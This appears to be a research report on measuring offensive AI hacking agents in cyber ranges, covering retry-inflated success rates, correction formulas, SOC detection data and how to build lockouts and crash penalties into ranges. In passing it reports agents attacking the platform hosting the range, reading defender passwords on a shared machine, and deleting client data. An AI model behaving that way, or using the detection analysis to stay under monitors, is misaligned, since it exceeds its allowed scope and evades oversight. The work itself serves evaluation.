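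AISI's technical report on Zero Energy is the place to look for counts of failed attempts, crashes, lockouts and alerts, since news coverage concentrated on completion rates, times and costs. There must have been many failed attempts. AISI writes that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, and such research normally involves many failed experiments.

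### Faults that count against the agent

AISI excluded one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy because an infrastructure fault unrelated to the model cut it short. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the result would have been 11 of 12, or 92%, and some readers would have concluded that the newer model was more reliable.

One lost run makes little difference, but evaluators who use somebody else's range can lose many. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested agents on Dante, a practice network from the training company Hack The Box with 15 machines on two subnets and 27 flags. Their attacking agent captured 52% of the flags. The researchers could not inspect the machines or install their own software on them.

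An agent reaches a hosted lab like Dante through a VPN, an encrypted connection across the internet, and its hacking tools run at the evaluator's end. If the VPN drops or a tool hangs, the agent stops receiving responses. To the agent, this can look just as if it had crashed a server or a defender had blocked it. An evaluator who can't see inside the lab's machines may also struggle to tell the difference.

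Real intruders also lose connections, but they usually reconnect and still have their footholds. If a dropped VPN ends the run, the range is harsher than a live network, and the score is too low for a reason unrelated to hacking skill.

Leaving out the affected runs does not always solve the problem. Suppose an agent makes ten runs, six of them lose their connection, and the agent succeeds in two of the other four. Its success rate is 20% if all the runs count and 50% if only the completed ones do. The 50% figure may be too high. Long runs have more time to lose their connection, and the hardest attempts tend to be long, so the four completed runs may include too many quick successes.

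Excluding broken runs can also hide the failures that the audit is meant to find. An agent that scans a network too fast can overload the VPN, and on a live network the same scan might have crashed a router or alerted the SOC. If the evaluator attributes every broken run to infrastructure faults, the results will omit the agent's most serious mistakes. It is better to decide before testing which faults justify excluding a run, and to publish how many runs were excluded and why.

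Testing on a second range can sometimes show whether a low score comes from a weak agent or a faulty connection. In tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the small model alias2-mini captured only 1 of Dante's 27 flags, a result that could by itself reflect a technical problem. But it also captured none on MHBench, an open-source range platform with its own infrastructure, so limited hacking ability is the more likely explanation.

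### What a pass rate hides

Even in a perfectly reliable range, a pass rate measures only how runs end. Suppose two agents each reach the goal in eight of ten runs. In a typical successful run, one fails three times, while the other fails 60 times, locking accounts and crashing services. Only the first has much chance against a company that investigates crashes.

The two Astra models may be a mild example. Both succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 2.8 times as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's and cost 2.6 times as much. Extra failed tries could account for part of the difference, but GPT-6 Astra could also run more slowly, cost more per token or think for longer between actions, and times and costs alone can't distinguish these explanations.

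For The Last Ones, AISI plots the best and worst runs at each token budget alongside the average, and Liu and colleagues do the same for three runs at each step budget. These plots show how much an agent's progress varies from run to run, but not how many failures came before each success, because an agent that passes a stage on its fortieth try moves up the chart by the same amount as one that passes on its first.

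Most of the missing information is in logs that the range already keeps or could easily keep. Booz Allen, for instance, scores models in its Cyber Weapon Index using network traffic and logs from individual machines, domain controllers and intrusion detection systems, rather than relying on model-generated reports of their actions. The same kinds of logs can supply the following counts.

| Count | Where to find it | What it reveals |
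|---|---|---|
| Failed logins for each account, with times | Security logs on the domain controllers | Which accounts would have locked under a given policy |
| Actual lockouts | Windows event 4740 | Whether lockout was on, and how often the agent triggered it |
| Services that stopped unexpectedly, and for how long | Windows events 7031 and 7034, and the service's next start | How many crashes there were, and how fast the range repaired them |
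| Exploit tries against each machine, including failures | The agent's transcript, matched with network traffic | How many tries lie behind each success |
| Alerts, by machine and time | Endpoint protection and intrusion detection | When a SOC could first have noticed the agent |
| Restarts and restores during the run | The hypervisor's log and the evaluator's scripts | How many second chances the agent received |

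Transcripts alone can undercount failed logins. An agent can start a password-guessing tool with one command, and the tool may then send 500 logins that all fail, which the domain controller records individually but the transcript shows as one action. The larger number is the right one for judging lockouts, but the smaller may be more useful for understanding how the agent makes decisions, so it helps to publish both.

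Even when lockout was off, an evaluator can compare the times of failed logins with the 10/10/10 baseline to find when an account would first have locked. After that point, the log is a less reliable guide to what the agent would have done with lockout on, since it might have waited, switched to another account or given up on passwords. The same problem applies to crashes in a range that restarts services immediately.

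Some failed tries matter more than others. On most networks nobody would care if an agent requested a missing web page, but sending a broken exploit to a domain controller may end the agent's operation. A corrected success rate therefore needs both the number of failures and an estimate of how likely each kind is to end the operation. If an evaluator can publish only one extra figure, the number of failed tries at each stage is probably the most useful, because readers can then apply their own estimates of that likelihood.

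## Estimating how much free retries raise a success rate

A short calculation turns a range score into a rough estimate of the success rate on a network where failure has consequences, but finding good inputs is much harder.

### A formula for one stage

Suppose an agent has to pass the stages of an attack in order, and it keeps trying each stage until it succeeds or a failure ends the operation. The attempt success probability, p, is the chance that a single try works. The fatal failure probability, h, is the chance that a failed try ends the operation. Each try therefore succeeds with probability p, fails fatally with probability (1 − p)h, or fails harmlessly with probability (1 − p)(1 − h), which leaves the agent at the same stage.

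Harmless failures only delay the outcome, so what matters is whether a success or a fatal failure comes first. The chance of passing the stage is the chance of a success divided by the chance of either:

q = p / (p + (1 − p)h)

An attack with n such stages succeeds with probability q to the power n. If retries are free, h is 0 and q is 1, so an agent with unlimited tries and some chance of success at each stage eventually passes them all.

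The table works this through for three agents and ten stages. The numbers are an illustration and don't describe any real network.

| p | Average failures over ten stages, if failure is free | h = 0 | h = 1% | h = 5% | h = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100% | 91% | 61% | 16% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 100% | 68% | 16% | 0.3% |

All three agents get a perfect score in a range where every failure can be undone. If one failure in 20 is fatal, the first agent's success rate barely drops, while the third's falls to one in six. The right correction therefore depends on how reliable the agent is on each try, which a pass rate doesn't measure. A flat discount, such as halving every range score, would lower the first agent's score far too much and the third's too little.

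The evaluator can count failed tries at each stage instead of estimating p directly. An agent fails f = (1 − p)/p times on average before it succeeds, so the formula becomes q = 1/(1 + hf).

Actual runs also have a limited budget of tries, which reduces the advantage of free retries. An agent with a 10% chance per try and at most ten tries has a 65% chance of passing a stage when failures have no consequences, and about a 55% chance when h is 5%. With unlimited tries, the same agent's chance would fall from 100% to 69%. The drop is smaller under a tight budget because the budget already cuts off many of the long strings of failures that would have led to a penalty on a live network.

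### Recounting the logged runs

Another method uses the logs of completed runs. The evaluator finds the first event in each run that would have ended the operation on a live network, cuts the run there, and counts a success only if the agent had already reached the goal. Suppose an agent succeeded in eight of ten runs, but in five of those eight it first crashed a domain controller that defenders would have investigated before restarting. Its corrected score is three out of ten.

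Most failures might or might not be fatal, so the evaluator can weight each one by h, its chance of being fatal. A successful run with k failed tries then counts as (1 − h) to the power k of a success. Suppose two agents each succeed in eight of ten runs, and h is 5%. If one has three failures per successful run, its success rate falls from 80% to 69%. If the other has 60, its rate falls to about 4%. When failures are independent and h is constant, this recount gives the same answer on average as the formula, but it is less sensitive to messy data because it uses the actual number of failures in each run.

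The evaluator also has to decide where to cut. An agent that sets off an alert and reaches the goal an hour later has succeeded if the analysts needed three hours to respond. The log's times may also be wrong. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, ran an automated attacker against eight machines protected by Microsoft's commercial EDR product. For some of its blocking rules, the product reports a given program only once an hour, however often the rule fires. Median gaps between a logged block and the nearest matching attack ranged from 8 to 24 minutes. A cut based on such a log could come at the wrong moment or miss a fatal event.

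Even with perfect logs, the recount is biased because the agent had no reason to avoid failures that had no consequences. If it had known that failures would have consequences, it might have checked a program's version before attacking it, or stopped guessing passwords before the account locked, and there might have been six failures instead of 60. The recount therefore gives too low a score to an agent that would have adapted.

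The bias can also be in the opposite direction. A careful agent uses more time and tokens on each action, so it may run out of budget or give up on a stage it would have passed by persisting. Some agents would not adapt much even if they were told the consequences of failure, since models often fail to notice the damage they cause. The recount is best read as an estimate of what would happen if the agent behaved on a live network exactly as it did in the range. To learn whether it would behave differently, an evaluator has to tell it the consequences of failure and run the test again.

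### How long intruders stay, and who finds them

There are no published estimates of h. A failed try ends an operation through detection only if it triggers an alert, the alert leads to an investigation, and the investigation leads to eviction. Each available statistic covers only part of that chain.

The best-known figure is dwell time, how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone discovers the intrusion. Mandiant, Google's incident response business, found a median of 14 days in the cases it investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before (*M-Trends 2026 Report*, 2026). The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

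| Who first revealed the intrusion | All cases | Ransomware cases |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 41% |
| An outside party | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

Ransomware groups reveal themselves to demand payment, so in those cases dwell time measures how long the attacker chose to wait and is a poor guide to how alert the defenders were. A summary on longform.social gives median dwell times of nine days for intrusions that organisations found themselves and 25 days for those that an outsider reported.

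A company whose SOC removes an intruder in ten minutes rarely needs to hire Mandiant, so Mandiant's sample leaves out many short intrusions, which raises the median. The sample also leaves out intrusions that nobody ever discovers, which lowers it. There is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

The figures also average over very different machines. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes espionage groups staying on routers and VPN devices, which usually cannot run EDR software. BRICKSTORM, malware found on such devices, had dwell times of nearly 400 days. The same mistake could have a far lower h on a router than on a laptop.

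*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, gives a very different picture of detection speed. It analyses records from a single SOC at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, including reports on 227 successful attacks from 2002 to 2022. Where the timing was known, the SOC detected 66% of attacks on the day they began. Working out what had happened took much longer, averaging 53 days in the more recent cases.

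NCSA's same-day figure of two-thirds and Mandiant's median of two weeks can both be right, because NCSA's files include loud attacks that were handled quickly and that nobody would call Mandiant about. They too omit any attack the SOC never found. NCSA also runs an open research network that people log in to from all over the world, so its experience may not carry over to a company behind a strict firewall.

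### What becomes of an alert

Whether anyone looks at an alert depends first on how many alerts there are. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security operations, notes that no standard benchmark exists for alert volume. It cites reports ranging from a few hundred alerts a day to well over ten thousand, including one source with a median of about 100 per organisation and nearly 1,000 at the largest. At NCSA, network monitoring alone produced an average of about 134,000 alerts a day until August 2020 and 25,000 a day from December 2020.

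Much of this spread comes from counting alerts at different stages of filtering. The SOC data behind *SherAgent* (2026), a system for investigating attacks, contained thousands of raw alerts a day in December 2025, but only hundreds needed a person after filtering. Each serious alert took an analyst 10 to 20 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 300 alerts would take 75 hours, or more than nine eight-hour shifts. NCSA's whole SOC had nine members, and about 13,800 alerts a day remained after automatic blocking.

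Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the later period by cause.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
| Harmless activity that correctly matched a rule | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The 0.01% is the share of alerts that came from successful attacks, not the chance that an attack's alerts lead to its discovery, so using it as a value for h would be a mistake. It also rests on very few attacks, since 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts in that row came from one break-in.

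An analyst who has seen thousands of scans by colleagues and contractors has some reason to assume that the next one is harmless too. NCSA's own security scans and the testers it had hired together set off about 2.9 million alerts. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC staff and interviewed 21. They found that most so-called false positives were true alarms that had a legitimate explanation and that analysts may choose to ignore.

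Failed attacks usually had small consequences. NCSA's system blocked the more than 720,000 addresses they came from without needing an analyst. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of a SOC that monitors networks for other organisations, reports that the SOC does not tell its customers about most unsuccessful attacks. For failures against the outside of a network, h seems to be close to zero, because the intruder loses an address and can usually get another.

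In one of NCSA's cases, the attacker set off far more alerts after getting in than before. In October 2021, someone scanned at least 175 of NCSA's machines on five days. The scans raised five alerts, and nothing came of them. At 3:42 in the morning on November 10, the same attacker found a database server with an account that had no password. Getting in raised no alert. Two minutes later the attacker began using the server to scan other networks and guess passwords there. The server generated 1,100 alerts, while the average machine at NCSA generated 0.14 in four hours. At 7:11 an analyst cut the server off.

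The same intruder's noise had no consequences for a month, then led to the loss of the foothold in under three and a half hours. Of the 11 successful attacks that Yang and colleagues could compare with alert data, seven were discovered through network monitoring and four through reports from account owners or other outsiders. The alerts came only from network traffic, and the researchers had no data from EDR software, which might have caught some of what the network sensors missed.

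### What security software misses

AV-Comparatives' independent *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test* (2025) tested 12 EDR products against 50 attacks, each with three phases: gaining a foothold, spreading, and stealing or damaging something. The products automatically stopped between 74% and 100% of the attacks in the first phase, and between 94% and 100% by the end of the second. By the end of the third, every product had stopped every attack.

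Karantzas and Patsakis (2021), in *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats*, found that the products they tested failed to prevent or even log most of the attacks. The study is five years old, and SC Magazine's *EDR study to undergo re-tests after ‘misclassification’ error with selected systems* (2021) reports that the researchers had tested the wrong software for five of the 11 vendors and had to repeat those tests.

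Prinos and Brush's 2026 results look a little like both. Across their first and last tests, Microsoft's product detected between 86% and 100% of the attacker's actions but prevented only 0% to 15%. The detection figures are generous. For example, one rule against stealing passwords fired 55 times during a campaign with 370 such attempts, but mostly in response to ordinary Windows activity. Prinos and Brush tested one attacker against one product in one lab, and both work for the company that makes the attacking software.

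The results disagree partly because they measure different units. AV-Comparatives scores whole attacks, so a product needs to stop each attack only once, while Prinos and Brush score single actions. If software blocked 3% of actions independently, it would block at least one action in 95% of 100-action attacks. An agent that tries many actions will therefore run into defences that look weak when measured one action at a time.

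Selection also affects the published results, because vendors that failed the 2025 test could remain anonymous, and two did. PR Newswire's *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed the newer round. AV-Comparatives' *EDR-Detection-Validation Certification Test 2026* (2026) switched off blocking and checked 14 stages of one attack separately. It names only the nine products that passed, and a product could pass by showing activity in most stages. The test separates alerts from telemetry, meaning records that an analyst can find only by searching for them. This helps in estimating h, because telemetry does not start an investigation by itself.

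None of this narrows h down much. Suppose that 90% of failed actions on a monitored machine raise an alert, that analysts properly investigate one alert in ten, and that half of those investigations end the operation. Then h is 4.5%. All three numbers are guesses. Analysts could properly investigate only one alert in a thousand at an overwhelmed SOC, or nearly every alert at a small company with a quiet network, which would make h about 0.05% or 45%. For the agent that succeeds on one try in five, the chance of completing ten stages is 98% at the lower value of h and practically zero at the higher one.

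With so much uncertainty, it may be better to calculate how high h would have to be to halve the score. For ten stages, this threshold is 0.072 divided by the average number of failures per stage. The agent with p = 0.9 loses half its score when about 65% of its failures are fatal. The threshold is about 7% for p = 0.5 and 1.8% for p = 0.2. An evaluator can publish the threshold without knowing anything about the reader's network, and a reader who knows the network can judge whether h is likely to be above or below it.

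### Hours or actions

Dwell time suggests another way to estimate the risk of discovery. If the chance of discovery is the same in every hour, and the median time to discovery is M hours, an intrusion lasting t hours is noticed with probability 1 − 2^(−t/M). An agent like GPT-6.2 Astra, whose median time on Zero Energy is about 15 hours, looks very safe by this measure. If the median discovery time is ten days, close to the nine days for intrusions that organisations find themselves, defenders would notice a 15-hour intrusion only about 4% of the time.

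But if each failed action carries a risk, finishing quickly gives no protection. The table compares a fast, careless agent with a slow, careful human, using an h of 5% for the last column.

| Intruder | Duration | Failed tries | Discovered, if risk is per hour | Stopped, if risk is per failed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 15 hours | 40 | 4% | 87% |
| Human | 10 days | 5 | 50% | 23% |

The choice of unit determines which of them is in more danger. It also affects how reliable dwell time is as a guide to the risk AI agents face. Mandiant's median comes from intrusions carried out mostly at a human pace. If an agent performs ten days' worth of noisy actions in 15 hours, and intruders are detected because of noise, its risk of detection is closer to 50% than 4%.

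NCSA's records partly support both views. The attacks that its network monitoring detected usually involved scanning, password guessing or other heavy traffic after the break-in. The monitoring raised no useful alert when intruders only stole a few credentials or sent a small number of phishing emails, which favours counting actions. But the clock also matters, because discovery depends on when analysts are working. Attacks began on every day of the week and at all hours, while the SOC discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning. It discovered the most attacks on Mondays and the fewest on Sundays.

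Speed can also let an intruder finish before a response that has already started takes effect. In the database case, the analyst cut off the server 3 hours and 27 minutes after the first alert. A run that finished within that time would have succeeded no matter how many alerts it set off. Most of the attacks examined for *SherAgent* were over within four hours, but even the fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five.

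The choice of data matters almost as much as the choice of unit. If defenders detect 66% of attacks within a day, as NCSA did, and the risk of detection is constant from hour to hour, they would notice a 15-hour intrusion about 49% of the time. On the same assumption, Mandiant's 14-day median gives 3%. Neither dataset fits a constant hourly risk very well, since some intrusions come to light within minutes and others last more than a year. With such a wide spread, the median is little help in estimating the chance of detection in the first 15 hours.

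When both kinds of risk are present, the evaluator can multiply the two chances of survival. The agent in the table would have a 96% chance of surviving the risk from elapsed time and a 13% chance of surviving the risk from its failures, so about a 12% chance of surviving both. This calculation requires the duration and number of failures for each run.

### Where the assumptions break

The formula treats tries as independent, but an agent's tries at a stage have a lot in common because the same model makes them with the same knowledge. Suppose that in half its runs an agent thinks of the right approach and succeeds on 40% of tries, and in the other half it never finds that approach and always fails. Its average success per try is 20% and its range score is 50%. At one stage with an h of 5%, a fatal-failure rule would lower that score only to about 47%, because most of the failures happen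 in runs that were going to fail anyway. Putting the 20% average into the formula would instead predict a drop from 100% to 83%. It is therefore safer to correct a score using the failures from successful runs than the failures from all runs.

A failed attempt can also change p for the next one, lowering it if the exploit leaves the service unstable and raising it if the agent learns from an error message what to fix.

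Assuming a constant h is harder to justify, because defenders often tolerate a little noise and then react to a lot of it. Suppose the first 19 failures have no consequences and the 20th always ends the operation. On average, this allows as many failures as an h of 5%, but it gives quite different results over ten stages.

| p | Constant h of 5% | Operation ends at the 20th failure |
|---|---|---|
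| 0.9 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 97% |
| 0.2 | 16% | 5% |

A threshold does less harm to agents that fail occasionally and more to those that fail constantly. Prinos and Brush accidentally found a similar effect. Alerts from earlier tests built up in Microsoft's product and raised its risk rating for the lab's machines. It then began locking accounts and isolating machines so quickly that several tests in a row produced almost no results, and the researchers had to clear the old alerts between tests. The risk from an action therefore depended on earlier alerts as well as the action itself. It also changed for no reason the researchers could identify. Two tests run two days apart with the same settings produced 111 and 991 containment events.

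Bursts of failures can have the opposite effect. Zeek, the monitoring tool at NCSA, combines related scanning alerts, so an intruder who scans 200 machines may cause only one alert. Counting 200 separate chances of discovery would greatly exaggerate the risk. The same is true of alerts about a password-guessing tool, but not of lockouts. An evaluator could reasonably use one value of h per burst for detection and another per login for lockouts.

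The formula also assumes a single route past each stage. If the intruder has two independent routes and a "fatal" failure closes only one of them, the agent with p = 0.2 completes ten stages about 75% of the time instead of 16%. This correction applies to crashed services and locked accounts, but not to an investigation that leads to eviction, since the SOC will remove the intruder from both routes. An extra route can even lower the success rate if it is a decoy, because the agent collects failures there without getting closer to the goal.

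### Stealth and persistence

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, formally modeled this kind of trade-off. They asked when a government should use a cyber resource, meaning a way of exploiting a weakness in a particular target. Using it now may reveal it, but if the government waits, the target may find and fix the weakness first.

They define two probabilities. Stealth, S, is the chance that the resource will still work in the next period, such as a year later, if its owner uses it now. Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work if the owner does not use it. The owner knows what is at stake today but not what will be at stake later, and uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold T. If G(T) is the average gain from a use at that threshold, s is the stakes in a given period, and w discounts the future, the value V of the resource is:

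V = Pr(s ≥ T) × (G(T) + wSV) + (1 − Pr(s ≥ T)) × wPV

The first part covers periods when the owner uses the resource, and gains something but may lose it. The second covers periods of waiting.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by a die roll and w set to 0.9. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at only 0.1, the best policy is to wait for a 3 or higher, which makes the resource worth 4.29. If stealth rises to 0.8, the best policy is to use the resource every time, and its value rises to 12.5. High persistence instead favors waiting for higher stakes, because the owner loses little by the delay.

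Axelrod and Iliev's model only partly resembles the retry formula. Their 1 − S is roughly equivalent to h, but it applies to every use, including successful ones, which is an improvement for a resource that defenders can recognise after it has worked. The model also includes a per-period risk, 1 − P, from the passage of time. It leaves out the chance that a use will simply fail, and it doesn't cover retries within the same intrusion. Its time scale is also far longer. As a guide to stealth, Axelrod and Iliev cite a 2012 figure of 312 days for the average life of attacks using flaws unknown to the software's maker.

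Axelrod and Iliev's historical cases are weaker evidence than their mathematics. They argue that the makers of Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had good reason to use it at once because it was stealthy, going undetected for 17 months, but unlikely to last if they waited. They also explain an Iranian attack on Saudi Aramco as rational because the stakes were high enough to justify haste, even though the company noticed it promptly and finished most of the clean-up within four days. Because the stakes and probabilities are estimated after the fact, the model could be made to fit many decisions, although Axelrod and Iliev do conclude that China acted too early when it cut off rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010.

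In a range with no lasting consequences, a resource survives whether or not the agent uses it, so the model's S and P are both 1. In the die example, using the resource every time is then worth 35, while waiting for a 5 or 6 is worth about 18. Holding back gains nothing in such a range, so it is sensible for an agent to try its only exploit immediately.

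## Building lockouts, crashes and lasting damage into a range

Range builders can make failures last partly by not undoing them. Some builders switch off account lockout or ignore the crashes that exploits cause, and *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) argues that this misrepresents automated attacks. The study therefore tested its agent on Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a public practice network with five Windows servers, three domains and simulated users.

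### Setting up the lasting effects

The builder first has to choose which failures to model. An attack tree, a diagram of the routes to the goal and the conditions each step needs, shows which failures would close a route. Irregular builds its scenarios around such trees. A crash on a machine that no route uses makes the range more realistic, but it can't change the result unless somebody investigates it.

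Each failure needs a trigger, a lasting effect and a repair time. Real triggers are better than scripted ones where practical. For example, the builder can turn on Windows account lockout and turn off automatic restarts, instead of writing a program that randomly decides whether each exploit causes a failure. If randomness is unavoidable, the evaluator should draw the random numbers in advance and use the same ones for every model. A script can act as the administrator by restarting a service or unlocking an account after a set time.

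Nothing else should repair the damage during the run. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues tested defending agents on a network of 37 virtual machines. They restored a snapshot before each two-hour run and waited half an hour for the network to settle. At first, the simulated office workers could turn machines on, as real ones can, and kept restarting machines that the defending agent had shut down, so the researchers had to remove that ability.

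The agent's memory is separate from the state of the range. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes an agent with a planner, which keeps the overall plan, and executors, which each carry out one task and are then discarded along with their memory. A locked account stays locked, but the next executor has no record of it unless the planner wrote it down. If an agent locks the same account twice, the cause may therefore be missing memory rather than recklessness, and the fault may lie in the software around the model. The 2025 version of this agent could also resume an old test from a saved plan, which makes sense only if the evaluator also restores the range to its state when the plan was saved.

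The log should record each failure, whether the agent, the administrator script or the range itself caused it, and when it was repaired. Cochise records every command with its output, and keeps its program and logs on a separate computer that the agent cannot alter. This separation is worth copying because, in tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an attacking agent that could not reach its targets began attacking the platform that hosted the range. An attacking agent also read the defender's instructions, which contained administrator passwords, on a machine that the two agents shared. An agent that found the repair script in the same way could unlock its own accounts.

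### A worked example

Suppose a range has eight machines, and the agent starts with a foothold on a laptop. Its goal is a file on a finance server, and the quickest route goes through an old inventory service. Only three staff accounts can use that service, and the agent has the password to one of them. The run lasts eight hours. These figures are illustrative.

| Failure | Trigger | Lasting effect | Repair |
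|---|---|---|---|
| Locked account | Tenth failed login within ten minutes | Nobody can use the account | The administrator script unlocks it after an hour |
| Lost account | Second lockout of the same account | The administrator script changes the password | None during the run |
| Crashed service | An exploit stops the inventory service | Nobody can use the service | The administrator script restarts it after two hours |

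A careless agent might run a password-guessing tool against the whole staff list, including the account it already has. This would lock all three accounts and keep the agent out of the service for an hour. If the agent did this again, it would lose the route permanently, because it would no longer know any working password. With 50 spare accounts, the same mistakes would hardly matter.

Each exploit attempt against the inventory service takes five minutes and has a 25% chance of working, a 25% chance of crashing the service and a 50% chance of doing nothing. A success and a crash are therefore equally likely to come first. If the service restarted immediately after a crash, the agent could keep trying and would almost always succeed. With a two-hour repair, it gets at most four chances in an eight-hour run, and its success rate is 94%, which may be a smaller drop than the builder expected.

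### End the run, delay the agent or deduct points

Suppose a second agent avoids the fragile service and uses a slower route that works in 80% of runs and never takes more than two hours. Which agent scores better depends on how the evaluator penalizes a crash.

| Charge for a crash | Hasty agent | Cautious agent |
|---|---|---|
| None (immediate restart) | Almost 100% | 80% |
| The run ends | 50% | 80% |
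| Two-hour delay in an eight-hour run | 94% | 80% |
| Two-hour delay in a two-hour run | 50% | 80% |
| 10 points off a success worth 100, immediate restart | 90 points | 80 points |
| 30 points off a success worth 100, immediate restart | 70 points | 80 points |

Ending the run at the first serious mistake measures how often an agent reaches the goal before making one. This suits failures that would almost certainly lead to eviction, but it is too harsh for most crashes, which administrators tend to blame on ordinary faults. It also prevents the evaluator from seeing whether the agent could have recovered. One solution is to let the agent continue, then score the run both in full and only up to the first serious mistake, as in the recount of logged runs, and publish both results.

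A delay lets the evaluator measure recovery, and it is closest to what a crash does on a live network. But its effect depends on the length of the run. In the two-hour run, the hasty agent gets only one chance, as if the crash had ended the run. The evaluator also has to limit the agent's time, because an agent limited only by tokens can wait two hours while using almost no tokens.

In *StealthBench*, Dawson and Wood (2026) tested how discreetly agents carry out hacking tasks. Their software stopped any command after 30 seconds, but some of the targets' rate limits took 60 seconds to clear. They acknowledge that this made waiting awkward and may have encouraged agents to look for ways around the limits.

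Deducting points takes every failure into account, so it gets more information from a few runs. But the evaluator has to choose how many points to deduct, and in the example the ranking reverses when the deduction for a crash exceeds 20 points. An agent that always succeeds but causes some damage can also get the same total as one that avoids damage but often fails.

Dawson and Wood report clean and reckless successes separately, which avoids having to set a penalty for recklessness. A panel of three AI judges rated 43.8% of 771 runs by eight models as clean successes and 24.5% as reckless successes. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest rate of clean successes at 53.8%, but another 27.4% of its runs were reckless successes. Trinity Large was reckless in only 6.1% of runs, partly because it solved far fewer tasks. The reckless label covers successful actions as well as failed ones, such as deleting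 a client's data to complete a task.

A delay is usually the best way to build crashes and lockouts into a range, with the number of failures published next to the success rate. Points are more useful as a summary for readers who can also see the failure counts.

### Ho's pilot

Ho's 2026 Stanford course project, *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, tried penalizing agents for damage. Four models each spent up to 30 minutes on two simulated targets, a business website and a water-treatment plant. Each run had its own copy of the target. The agents received rules of engagement (the limits a client sets for a penetration test) and had to report the weaknesses they found. Ho compared their reports with a list of known weaknesses, 11 for the website and 10 for the plant.

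An automatic checker tested every 20 seconds whether the target still worked for an ordinary user and, at the plant, whether chemical levels were safe. Availability is the share of these checks that passed. A separate risk score is 1 / (1 + L), where L is a weighted total of harmful events, so a higher score means less harm. On the website, the harmful events were exposing personal records and viewing pages with login details, and at the plant they were unsafe changes to the controls.

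| Model | Target | Weaknesses found | Availability | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | Website | 7 of 11 | 0.65 | 0.0008 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Website | 8 of 11 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | Website | 0 of 11 | 1.00 | 0.6897 |
| Qwen3 235B | Website | 1 of 11 | 1.00 | 0.6897 |
| Claude Haiku | Water plant | 8 of 10 | 0.17 | 0.6061 |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | Water plant | 2 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.6897 |
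| Gemini Flash Lite | Water plant | 1 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.6897 |
| Qwen3 235B | Water plant | 1 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.6897 |

Claude Haiku found by far the most at the water plant, but about five in six of the checks failed during its run, even though it made only one recorded unsafe change. A single mistake with a lasting effect could explain this, though Ho does not say that the change caused the failed checks. Either way, counting mistakes would have missed most of the harm, so there is good reason to measure how long damage lasts.

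The risk score is less convincing. Runs with no recorded violation got 0.6897 instead of 1, so L must have started at 0.45, and Ho does not explain why. Claude Haiku's unsafe change at the water plant added only 0.2 to L. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's website run exposed 21,619 records (counting repeats), included 33 views of login details, and had an L of around 5,000. By this measure, the website run was tens of thousands of times worse than the unsafe change at the plant. Ho chose the weights by hand and says future versions should calibrate them.

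How the two scores are combined can also change which run looks safer. Ho suggests multiplying them when a single figure is needed, but averages them for a statistical analysis. When the scores are averaged, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini's website run (0.50) looks safer than Claude Haiku's water-plant run (0.39). Multiplying reverses the order, giving Codex Mini 0.0002 and Haiku 0.10.

The study had only eight runs, all with small, cheap models. Each model tried each target once, so the results don't show whether Claude Haiku would disrupt the plant again. Ho's analysis attributes 75% of the variation in safety scores to differences between models and 22% to how particular models did on particular targets, but with one run per pair, the second figure includes random variation between runs. Ho warns against treating the results as a ranking.

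The pilot also studied safe penetration testing, so its penalties reflect harm to the client. A thief would count 21,619 exposed records as a success. Downtime harms an intruder only if it closes a route or attracts attention. An evaluator studying attackers could reuse Ho's regular service checks but would need a different L.

### Where the prices come from

Nyberg and colleagues used a penalty that grew the longer harm lasted. An outside party rated each machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. At every time step, the defender was penalized by the confidentiality and integrity ratings of each machine the attacker controlled, and by the availability rating of each machine the defender had shut down. Cutting a machine off from other parts of the network carried half the penalty of shutting it down. An evaluator could penalize an attacker for a crashed service in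 the same way, so that a two-hour outage carries a larger penalty than a ten-minute one.

Even when the ratings came from outside, the result depended on the relative sizes of the penalties. Against an attacker that took the most direct path, with no simulated users, doing nothing incurred an average penalty of 2,904. The best trained agent incurred 3,214 because its shutdowns were heavily penalized. Raising the penalty for compromised machines by about 25% would have made the agent better than doing nothing. With simulated users, whose activity set off false alarms, that penalty would have had to more than triple.

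Penalties are easier to apply in a simulator, a program that models a network without running real machines, because it keeps an exact record of what the attacker has done. Nyberg and colleagues trained their agents in one. In the range, the attacking program never read any sensitive files, so they counted a machine's data as stolen once the program could run commands there with elevated rights. Simulators can also leave out the most serious consequence of an attacker's mistake, which is the end of the attack. In the CAGE challenges, which use the simulator CybORG, the defender can never fully expel the attacker.

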